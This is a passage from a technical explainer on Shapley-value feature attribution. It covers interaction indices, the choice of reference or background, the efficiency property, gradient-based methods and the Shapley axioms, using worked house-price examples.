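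Opposing effects also nearly cancelled in a small decision tree that Kumar and colleagues trained to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one input, the tree predicted a probability of 0.01, against an average of 0.24. Knowing only the light level raised the expected probability from 0.24 to 0.40, but adding the light level once the hour was known lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. The attribution to light is the average of these two changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04 and looks negligible.

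A feature can even matter while every attribution is zero. In a three-feature game from *Dimensions of Power* (2026), the coalitions {1} and {2, 3} have value 1 and all others have value 0. Feature 1 gets 1 from its own dividend and −1/2 from each of its two pairs, whose dividends are −1. Features 2 and 3 each get 1/2 from the pair {2, 3} and −1/2 from their pair with feature 1.

### Attributions for pairs and larger groups

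One remedy is to report joint effects separately. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced SHAP interaction values, which form a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. The entry for features i and j is

Φ_ij = the sum over all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2(n − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

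The second bracket measures how much the presence of j changes the marginal contribution of i. The 2 in the denominator splits this effect equally between Φ_ij and Φ_ji. The diagonal entry Φ_ii, called the main effect, is the SHAP value φ_i minus the sum of the other entries in row i. Each row therefore adds up to its feature's SHAP value, and the whole matrix adds up to the prediction's deviation from the base value.

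| | A | G | T | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| G | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For the house, the matrix reproduces the dividends, but it doesn't when there are effects among three or more features. In a majority vote among three features, for example, a coalition has value 1 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. A pair's joint effect is +1 without the third feature and −1 with it, which averages to zero, so every off-diagonal entry is 0 and each diagonal entry is 1/3. The matrix sums to 1 but shows no interaction, even though each feature has value 0 alone.

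SHAP interaction values are based on the older Shapley interaction index, which doesn't preserve the total. Its single-feature terms are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to v(N) − v(∅), and the pair terms are added to that. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces a replacement that does preserve the total. For a chosen maximum size k, the Shapley–Taylor terms for all non-empty sets of up to k features sum to v(N) − v(∅). Each of these sets gets its own dividend, and the dividend of any larger set is split equally among its subsets of size k.

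*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) preserves the same total differently. It uses weighted least squares to choose terms for sets of up to k features, so that the terms for the subsets of each coalition S add up as closely as possible to v(S). It gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which forces an exact match for those two and so guarantees the total.

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values attribute the prediction to sets of up to n features, and these values plus the base value sum to f(x). They are the SHAP values when n = 1, the SHAP interaction values when n = 2 (with the two halves of each pair's interaction combined), and the dividends when n is the total number of features.

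A game from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows how these methods differ. Each of three features adds 1, and having all three present adds a further c. With c = 12, the total to distribute is 15.

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 5 | 6 | – | 33 |
| SHAP interaction values, halves combined | −1 | 6 | – | 15 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 1 | 4 | – | 15 |
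| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −1 | 6 | – | 15 |
| 3-Shapley values (dividends) | 1 | 0 | 12 | 15 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that SHAP interaction values can produce negative main effects in this game. Their paper gives the main effect as 1 − c/3, but the terms would then sum to 3 + c/2 instead of 3 + c. The correct value is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. The objection is still valid, and for this game it applies equally to Faith-Shap.

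Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley–Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 to friction, so the full team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Because one person alone produces nothing, Shapley–Taylor with k = 2 gives each individual 0 and each pair +0.1, as if the people in a pair helped each other. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, much closer to the actual values of 1 and −0.1. Both sets of terms sum to 5.5.

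All the methods with a total of 15 also agree on the single-feature attributions. Splitting each pair's term equally between its two features gives every feature −1 + 6 = 5 or 1 + 4 = 5, depending on the method. Splitting the three-way dividend equally among the three features also gives 1 + 12/3 = 5. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) proves that second-order n-Shapley, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap terms always add back to the Shapley values. The choice between them therefore changes only how much of each attribution counts as joint.

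*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that an interaction can be negative because two features are substitutes for each other or because one switches the other off. None of these terms shows the reason. In a random forest for Boston house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes, and they suspected that correlation between the features was the cause.

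### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues keep the single-feature attributions and report a Shapley residual with each as a warning of lost information. If a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, its Shapley value equals that contribution and no information is lost. The residual measures how far a feature is from this case.

The calculation places the coalitions at the corners of a cube, with an edge from each coalition to every coalition formed by adding one feature. For feature i, it assigns i's marginal contributions to the edges where i joins and 0 to all the others. It then finds the game, with value 0 for the empty coalition, whose differences along the edges best fit these numbers by least squares. That game's value for the full coalition is φ_i, and the residual is what remains on each edge after subtracting the game's difference from the assigned number.

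For exclusive-or with an output of 1, feature 1 contributes 0 when it is added first and 1/2 when it is added second. The closest game gives the full coalition 1/4, which is feature 1's SHAP value, and leaves an error of magnitude 1/8 on each of the four edges. In the house model, the station's residual is zero, but the residuals of size and garden are not. Those two residuals add up to zero, so size and garden interact only with each other.

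Under the conditional value function, dependence between features also affects the residuals. Kumar and colleagues take the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), with standard normal features whose correlation is α. The SHAP values are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α, although the model has no interaction term. A large residual is therefore not enough to tell whether the model or the data caused it. The exact calculation also requires evaluating every coalition, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues had not tested whether residuals help people make better decisions.

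### Additive models

SHAP values can describe a generalized additive model without losing information, because the model has no joint effects to divide. Such a model adds up one function per feature, f_1(x_1) + ... + f_d(x_d), plus a constant, and each function can have any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that SHAP values recover these functions, up to constants, if the value function is interventional or the features are independent. More generally, n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap recover additive models with joint terms of up to n features when their own terms go up to at least that size.

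Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, extended the connection to dependent features under the conditional value function. They proved that SHAP values are enough to determine which function in a given class produced them only if no function in that class has joint dividends. They also trained additive models with random subsets of the features hidden, so that the models' components directly give SHAP values.

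Enouen and Liu therefore suggest training an additive model on the same data and being wary of SHAP if the additive model can't match the original. On a dataset of 200 bird species, a neural network classified 65.0% of images correctly, while a model that added up separate contributions from image patches classified 33.2% correctly. Allowing joint effects within blocks of 3 × 3 patches raised that to 46.8%. They conclude that SHAP oversimplifies the network, though they acknowledge that a better-designed additive model might narrow the gap.

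Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments, nearest-neighbour classifiers tended to be less accurate than additive models but had very strong interactions, so an additive model could match their accuracy without resembling them. Enouen and Liu also suggest testing whether an additive model can reproduce the original model's predictions, which is a better test. But under the conditional value function, even a model that passes this test can have joint effects when its features are correlated. For example, the model x₁ + 3x₂ is additive, yet its two features have a joint dividend of −4α at (1, 1).

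## The expected output that the sum is measured from

The attributions 35, 25 and 5 explain why the house's predicted price is 310 and not 245. If we measure from another starting price, the attributions for the same model and house have a different total, and sometimes a different feature has the largest attribution, but the starting price plus the attributions still equals the predicted price.

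### Three references for the house

The simplest reference is a single baseline input r. Known features keep their values from x, and unknown features take theirs from r:

v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere)

The base value is then f(r), and the attributions sum to f(x) − f(r). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. (Integrated gradients start from the same kind of baseline.) With m reference inputs r¹, ..., rᵐ, we average over them:

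v(S) = (1/m) × the sum over k of f(x on S, rᵏ elsewhere)

This is the interventional value function, and its base value is the mean output over the m inputs. These inputs can be a random sample of the data or a chosen subgroup, such as large houses only.

| Reference | Base value | Total | A | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single house (0, 0, 0) | 200 | 110 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| All eight kinds of house, equally likely | 245 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 5 |
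| Large houses only | 275 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The house (0, 0, 0) is small, has no garden and is far from a station. If we start from this house, size adds 40 when we reveal it before the garden and 80 when we reveal it after, so its attribution is the average, 60. If we compare with large houses instead, size gets an attribution of 0 because every house in the comparison is already large. A garden adds 60 to any large house, and half of the large houses already have one, so the garden's attribution is 30.

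All three rows are exact. The first explains why this house costs more than the plainest one, which is of little use to a buyer choosing between large houses. That buyer needs the third row, where the garden accounts for almost all of the difference.

A reference can also be chosen to keep a feature out of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may want a baseline that matches them on features they can't change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the attributions go to features the applicant can change.

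The same effect can also cause problems. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained an image classifier's output against an all-black baseline image. Black pixels received little attribution, even where they looked important, because they hardly differed from the baseline. When the baseline was 1,000 random training images instead, dark pixels received a large share of the attribution.

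### An average of comparisons

A feature's attribution against a background is the average of its attributions against each member of that background. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove this for interventional value functions in *The Explanation Game*, using the linearity of Shapley values. The separate comparisons for the house's size and garden are as follows.

| Reference house | A | G |
|---|---|---|
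| Small, no garden | 60 | 40 |
| Small, garden | 80 | 0 |
| Large, no garden | 0 | 60 |
| Large, garden | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

No single comparison gives size an attribution of 35 or the garden an attribution of 25, and no house costs 245. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" and warns that there may be no input whose output is E(f(x)).

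Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a particular hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 because its positive and negative values mostly cancelled, yet it had the largest attribution of the five features in more than 60% of the single comparisons. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the average.

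They also recommend starting from a contrastive question, which names the alternative. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the useful comparison is probably with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. One of their examples is a rejected loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Against all applications, the base value was 0.14, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00. Against accepted applications, the base value was 0.05, and the three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts were the main reason for the rejection in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11, but the second comparison also identified three smaller reasons.

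Chen and colleagues found a larger shift when they explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because older people are less active on average. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing such subgroups by clustering the data on meaningful features that people can't change.

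Attributions can sum exactly even when the reference is a poor choice. Merrick and Taly looked at a model that gave one person a low chance of earning over $50,000 a year. When they computed the base value from the data, it was 0.24, and the attribution to capital gains was −0.03. When they instead drew reference values uniformly from each feature's whole range, as one older method does, the base value rose to 0.82 and the attribution to capital gains became −0.79. This person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but nearly everyone in the uniformly sampled comparison group had some.

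### One total, two value functions

Even with the background fixed, there is a second choice to make. The conditional value function averages only over inputs that agree with x on the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a random input from the background, and X_S and x_S are the parts of X and x that belong to the features in S. In the earlier background, where large houses always have gardens and small ones never do, the conditional version split the total of 55 into 25, 25 and 5, and the interventional version split it into 30, 20 and 5. The difference comes from the coalition values. The station adds 5 to the value of any coalition it joins under both value functions, which leaves four values to compare.

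| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 255 | 255 |
| A | 305 | 275 |
| G | 305 | 265 |
| A, G | 305 | 305 |

When we know only that the house is large, the conditional average covers large houses, which all have gardens, and equals 305. In the interventional average, half of the large houses have no garden. Those cost 245 on average, so the interventional average is 275.

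Both columns start at 255 and end at the same value, so we can't use the sum to choose between them. Il Idrissi and colleagues make the same point more generally and conclude that no rule for dividing credit can fix a badly chosen value function.

Some methods use a different shortcut that does change the total. They draw each unknown feature separately from its own distribution, which also breaks the links between the unknown features. The house's total becomes 65, as it did when we replaced unknown features with their means. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with the product of two binary features that are always equal. Treating the features as independent lowers the product's base value from 0.5 to 0.25.

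### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The main objection to conditional values is that they can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary features that are always equal and take each value half of the time. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. Each feature's value determines the other's, so the conditional version gives each feature 1/4. The interventional version gives 1/2 to the first and 0 to the second.

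This is consistent with the rule that a dummy feature gets zero attribution. That rule is about contributions to the value function v, and the second feature makes a marginal contribution to the conditional v even though f doesn't use it.

The consequences for a fairness audit could be serious. Merrick and Taly describe a removals company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who is a good lifter, conditional values give 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, as if the model used both. Interventional values give 0.10 to his sex and 0 to his lifting. An auditor could also make the reverse mistake, seeing credit for a protected feature and wrongly concluding that the model uses it. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test on real data, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten measurements,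 but conditional values gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional values with a causal argument. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, however the real features affect one another. To find the effect of some inputs, we set them by hand and let the rest vary as they normally would, without conditioning on the values we set. The expected output is then the interventional v(S), and we don't need a causal model of houses or people to calculate it.

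In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations but assume that features are independent when computing them, so their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, calculates interventional values instead. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with interventional expectations from the start.

Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They fitted linear models and treated each feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean as the true attribution. Interventional values came closer to this than conditional values did, but the test was circular because that formula is the interventional value for a linear model.

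Conditional values are also hard to estimate. With continuous measurements, usually no other row in the data shares any feature value with x, so conditioning on even one feature leaves only x itself to average over. Every non-empty coalition then has the value f(x), and each of the n features gets 1/n of the total. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding slight noise to the data is enough to cause this. One can average over nearby rows instead, but they found that the attributions change with the definition of "nearby", and there is no obvious way to choose it.

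### The case for conditional values

The interventional average for the house includes large houses without gardens, although this background contains none. Suppose a second model predicts the same price as the first for every house that exists, but 60 more for a large house without a garden. The interventional attributions change from 30, 20 and 5 to 45, 5 and 5, while the conditional ones stay at 25, 25 and 5. Predictions for houses that don't exist have moved most of the garden's credit to the size, and we couldn't have used the training data to tell which model was better because it contained no such houses. Sarpong and Commey list staying close to the real data as the advantage of the conditional version and the difficulty of estimation as its disadvantage.

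Conditional values can credit a feature that the model does not use, which is appropriate when we want to measure how much knowing each feature helps us predict the model's output. For example, if only large houses have gardens, learning that a house has a garden should raise the price we expect, even from a model that uses only size. Interventional values measure how the model's output depends on its inputs, so they are better for checking whether a model uses a protected feature.

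Some disagreements are about the background rather than conditioning. Merrick and Taly consider a second hiring model that recommends only men who are good lifters. The model treats its two features alike, but for a man who is a good lifter, the interventional values are 0.05 for his sex and 0.45 for his lifting. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such results as failures of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a feature value further from its average should get more credit for moving the output away from the average. In this example, most applicants are men, so being a man explains little of what sets this applicant apart. This reply seems right if the attributions measure a deviation from the background.

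Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, reject both the conditional and the interventional value functions. In their example, age affects education, education affects seniority, and all of these affect salary. Conditioning on a degree changes the expected age, although giving someone a degree doesn't make them older. The interventional version avoids that but also ignores the degree's effect on seniority. Their value function sets the known features and propagates the effects through a causal graph. This requires knowing the graph, and a feature the model doesn't use can still get credit if it influences one the model does use.

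Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest judging a value function by how well the attributions match the model's formula. They take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, so the expected output is ρ. The conditional attribution of the first feature is

x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (ρ/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1)

They prefer an alternative that gives x₁ + x₁x₂/2 to the first feature and x₂ + x₁x₂/2 to the second. However, these values sum to f(x) instead of f(x) − ρ, so their total is measured from zero, not from the expected output. Subtracting ρ/2 from each expression gives the interventional values, which keep the simple formula and have the correct total.

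### Trees that supply their own reference

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg, Erion and Lee published for tree models in 2018, uses the number of training examples that reached each node of the tree instead of a background sample. To calculate v(S), it follows x down the tree. At a split on a known feature it takes x's branch, and at a split on an unknown feature it takes both branches and weights them by their training counts. With no features known, each leaf is weighted by its share of the training examples, so the base value is the tree's mean output over its training data.

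Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that this assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution depends on the order of the splits. In a version of the example without the station, the training data has 100 houses: 40 large with gardens, 40 small without, 10 large without and 10 small with. A large house with a garden costs 300 and the average price is 246, so its attributions sum to 54. One tree splits on size first and another on garden first, but they predict the same price for every house.

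| Method | A | G |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, size first | 41 | 13 |
| Path-dependent, garden first | 20 | 34 |
| Conditional | 29 | 25 |
| Interventional | 32 | 22 |

In the first tree, if we know the size but not the garden, the algorithm follows the branch for large houses, where 40 of 50 have gardens. The average in that branch, 288, is the conditional value. If we know the garden but not the size, the algorithm weights the two size branches equally and gets 260, the interventional value. In the second tree, the roles of size and garden are reversed. So the two trees compute the same function from the same data but give the larger attribution to different features, even though both sets of attributions sum to exactly 54.

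### How much the background moves the numbers

A small random background can change the ranking of the features. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows. For a neural network called FT-Transformer on a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers and ten features, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs, and the set of top three features differed in 49%. With 1,600 background rows, the top three differed in only 19% of pairs. On a small diabetes dataset, the top feature differed in only 5.9% of pairs.

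The attributions changed little, but several were so close in size that small changes reordered the features. Hwang and colleagues don't blame the background for all the variation, because their software also samples coalitions at random. On the credit data, though, their sampling budget was large enough to cover all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features, so the background is the likely cause there. The five runs reconstructed the same prediction to numerical precision, so checking the sum would not have revealed the differences between them.

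Summarising the background data by cluster centres instead of random rows made the explanations much more consistent between runs, but they often differed from explanations that used the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random rows. Attributions computed with cluster centres can be stable and still differ in meaning, because they measure contributions against a different background distribution.

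Feature importances averaged over many predictions are steadier. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, found nearly the same overall feature importances with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. This supports its global rankings, but explanations of individual predictions don't benefit from that averaging.

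*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) replaced random background rows with rows similar to the anomaly under study. For a medical clinic, this reduced the variability of KernelSHAP values by 35.7%. For a retail store, variability fell significantly for only one of the SHAP variants. The study measured variability across different anomalies, which may have different causes, so lower variability isn't necessarily better.

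Because an interventional attribution is an average over references, it has the usual confidence interval for a mean. Merrick and Taly calculate the attributions against each of m references, find their standard deviation s, and report the mean ± 1.96 s/√m. In the bicycle example, the 95% interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15 with 100 references, so its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

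Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind every published attribution. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single result. For an interventional explanation, a reader needs at least the base value, the number of background rows and the rule for choosing them. For a path-dependent explanation, the reader needs to know that the reference came from the tree. Next to the house's 35, 25 and 5, for example, we should print 245 and say that it is the average over all eight kinds of house. A buyer who only wants a large house would then know to ask for the other set of numbers.

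## How far the sum fixes the individual attributions

Efficiency is a single equation. For the house, it requires the three attributions to add up to 65, so we can choose any two freely and set the third to make up the difference. We could give all 65 to the station. We could also take any scores whose total isn't zero and multiply each by 65 over that total. For example, the positions of A, G and T in the alphabet (1, 7 and 20) have nothing to do with house prices, but rescaling them gives attributions of 2.3 for the size, 16.3 for the garden and 46.4 for the station, which satisfy efficiency.

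Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, rescaled a score that counts how often each feature differs between an input and its counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an altered input that changes the model's decision. To get a fixed total, they split each counterfactual's credit equally among the features it changes. In one of their examples, the model accepts an input if x₁ holds together with either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄. The counterfactual changes those four features and a fifth that the model ignores. The rescaled score gives all five features 1/5, while the Shapley values are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, and both sets sum to 1. In tests on three datasets, rescaling left the ranking of features almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

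### Weighting orders and sharing dividends

Two large families of efficient rules do use the coalition values. The Weber set contains every rule that chooses a probability for each joining order and gives each feature its expected marginal contribution. For the house, only the relative order of size and garden matters. If the size comes before the garden with probability q, the attributions are

φ_A = 40 − 10q, φ_G = 20 + 10q, φ_T = 5

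The size therefore gets between 30 and 40 and the garden between 20 and 30, which are far narrower ranges than efficiency alone allows. Il Idrissi and colleagues mention a method that changes the probabilities to reflect known causal links between the features. Their statement that only equal probabilities give the Shapley value is too strong, because any probabilities with q = 1/2 give it for the house. Even if the rule has to give Shapley values for every game, the probabilities aren't unique with four or more features. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 together produce the same marginal contributions as 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4, so we can move probability from one pair to the other.

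The Harsanyi set contains every rule that splits each coalition's dividend among its members in non-negative shares that sum to one. For the house, the only joint dividend is the 10 for size and garden, so the possible attributions are the same as before.

In general, the Harsanyi set is larger. Any weighting of orders gives a way of sharing dividends, because in each order a coalition's dividend goes to whichever of its members arrives last, but some ways of sharing dividends don't correspond to any weighting of orders. Suppose a coalition has value 1 if it contains feature 3 or both of features 1 and 2, and value 0 otherwise. The dividends are 1 for {3}, 1 for {1, 2} and −1 for {1, 2, 3}. If we give the dividend of {1, 2} to feature 1 and that of {1, 2, 3} to feature 2, the attributions are 1, −1 and 1. They sum correctly to 1, but feature 2 gets −1 although it never lowers any coalition's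 value. No weighting of orders could produce these attributions, because feature 2 would have to arrive before feature 1 in every order and also arrive last.

In *Probabilistic values for games*, Weber (1988) worked out what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), he showed that the weightings of orders are exactly the rules that are efficient and linear, give dummy features nothing, and satisfy a monotonicity condition. That condition rules out negative attributions in games like this one, where adding a feature never lowers the value.

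### Methods for neural networks

Several methods for neural networks reach an exact total without using coalitions. Integrated gradients gives feature i the attribution

(x_i − r_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from the baseline r to x

These attributions sum to f(x) − f(r) by the chain rule. Let g(t) = f(r + t(x − r)) be the model's output a fraction t of the way along the line from r to x. Then g′(t) is the sum over the features of (x_i − r_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with each derivative evaluated at r + t(x − r). Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(r), equals the sum of the attributions.

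We can apply this to the house if we let its features take any value between 0 and 1 and start from the plainest house, (0, 0, 0). Along the line, all three features equal t. The slope for size is 40 + 40t, which averages 60. The slope for the garden is 20 + 40t, which averages 40, and the slope for the station is always 10. These attributions sum to 110, the difference between 310 and 200, and each matches the Shapley value for this baseline. The two methods don't always match, however. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

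Sarpong and Commey point out that the proof works for any differentiable path with the same endpoints, provided the gradient is integrable along it. It also works for a path made of several straight pieces. For example, a path that raises the size from 0 to 1, then the garden, then the station gives attributions of 40, 60 and 10, which are the marginal contributions when the features join in that order.

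DeepLIFT keeps the total by accounting for the change at every neuron. Take a neuron that adds x₁ and x₂, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As the inputs go from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1), the result inside the neuron rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule therefore credits each unit of input change with 1/2, so each feature gets 1/2. Repeating this from layer to layer keeps the total at f(x) − f(r).

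Layer-wise relevance propagation passes back the output itself. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their values times their weights. If each neuron's shares sum to one, the attributions sum to f(x). One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable, so the shares no longer sum exactly to one. Some versions of the rule can also assign relevance to a feature that doesn't affect the model.

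Sarpong and Commey count this conservation of f(x) as completeness, but they define completeness as attributions summing to f(x) − f(r), which equals f(x) only when f(r) is zero. For the house, conserving relevance would mean distributing all 310 among the features, including the 200 that even the plainest house costs. Lundberg and Lee fit layer-wise relevance propagation into their framework by treating it as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

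### Methods that usually miss the total

Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, so they need not add up to the whole difference in output. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model 1 − e^(−5x). Its output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the right total for the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂, but not for the house example. There it gives 80, 60 and 10, which sum to 150 instead of 110, because it double-counts the extra 40 for a large house with a garden. Sarpong and Commey state that this method is complete only for linear models. But it is also complete, relative to an all-zero input, for networks built from neurons like the one above if the neurons have no constant terms. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, the products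 sum to f(x).

LIME perturbs the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a small additive model g to them, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Its regression allows an error at the original input just as it does anywhere else. Take a game that is worth 1 only when all three features are present. If we fit g to its eight coalition values with equal weights and no penalty for complexity, the best fit is

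g(z) = −1/4 + (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/4

For the full coalition, g gives 1/2 instead of 1. LIME's actual weights are larger for coalitions close to the full one, so the error would be different, but it need not be zero. Lundberg and Lee trace the failure to LIME's heuristic choice of weights, loss and penalty.

The coefficients of 1/4 in this fit are the features' Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value gives all coalitions of the other features equal weight:

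β_i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the three-feature game, each feature makes a difference to only one of the four coalitions it can join, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the total is 3/4. The Shapley value gives that one coalition a weight of 1/3, so each feature gets 1/3 and the total is 1.

The Banzhaf value gives each member of a coalition S 1/2^(|S|−1) of the coalition's dividend. This distributes the whole dividend of a single feature or a pair, but only three quarters of a three-way dividend and half of a four-way one. The house example has no three-way dividend, so its Banzhaf values are 35, 25 and 5, the same as its Shapley values. An exact total on a small example is therefore weak evidence that a method is efficient.

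Rescaling Banzhaf values to the correct total gives each feature 1/3 in the three-feature game. Albini and colleagues list the Banzhaf value among the rules that divide the full amount equally in such a game, but this is true only of the rescaled version. Rescaling also breaks additivity. For example, we can add a second game whose value is 1 whenever feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. Rescaling each game separately and adding the results gives 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33, but rescaling the combined game gives 1.43, 0.29 and 0.29.

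Even so, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that the Banzhaf value has computational advantages for trees and often ranks features much as the Shapley value does.

### Shapley's axioms

The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies efficiency and three other axioms. An attribution rule here assigns attributions to every value function on the same features.

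Symmetry requires features i and j to get equal attributions if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither. The dummy axiom requires a dummy feature to get zero. Additivity requires each feature's attribution in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its attributions in the two games.

Symmetry and the dummy axiom have no effect on the house by itself, because none of its features are interchangeable or dummies. Giving all 65 to the station would satisfy both. The axioms determine the attributions only because additivity connects the house to simpler games where symmetry and the dummy axiom apply.

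These simpler games are the unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition R, the unanimity game u_R has value 1 for every coalition that contains all of R and 0 for every other coalition. Since v(S) is the sum of the dividends of the subsets of S, any value function is a constant plus a sum of unanimity games multiplied by dividends. For the house,

v = 245 + 30u_{A} + 20u_{G} + 5u_{T} + 10u_{A,G}

Under any rule that satisfies the four axioms, every feature gets zero for the constant by the dummy axiom, because the constant adds nothing to any marginal contribution. In the game d × u_R, the features outside R are dummies and also get zero. The features in R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. Efficiency requires those amounts to sum to d, so each feature in R gets d/|R|. By additivity, a feature's total attribution is the sum of its equal shares of the dividends it takes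 part in, which is its Shapley value. The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

In this proof, the dummy axiom determines which features get nothing and symmetry determines which get equal amounts, but without efficiency the amount a could be anything. The Banzhaf value, for example, satisfies the other three axioms with a = d/2^(|R|−1). Neyman, Dubey and Weber, who regard efficiency as a natural requirement when the purpose is fair division, studied the rules that remain without it. Many of these rules are semivalues, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size.

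The other axioms are also necessary. Suppose we add a fourth feature D, the colour of the front door, which the model ignores. Each of these rules violates exactly one axiom.

| Rule | A | G | T | D | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each Shapley value | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | efficiency |
| Marginal contributions in the order A, G, T, D | 30 | 30 | 5 | 0 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 16.25 | 16.25 | 16.25 | 16.25 | dummy |
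| Equal shares for all features except dummies | 21.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0 | additivity |

The last rule breaks additivity because its attributions change if we treat the station as a separate model. It then gives 30 each to the size and the garden and 5 to the station.

### Young's version

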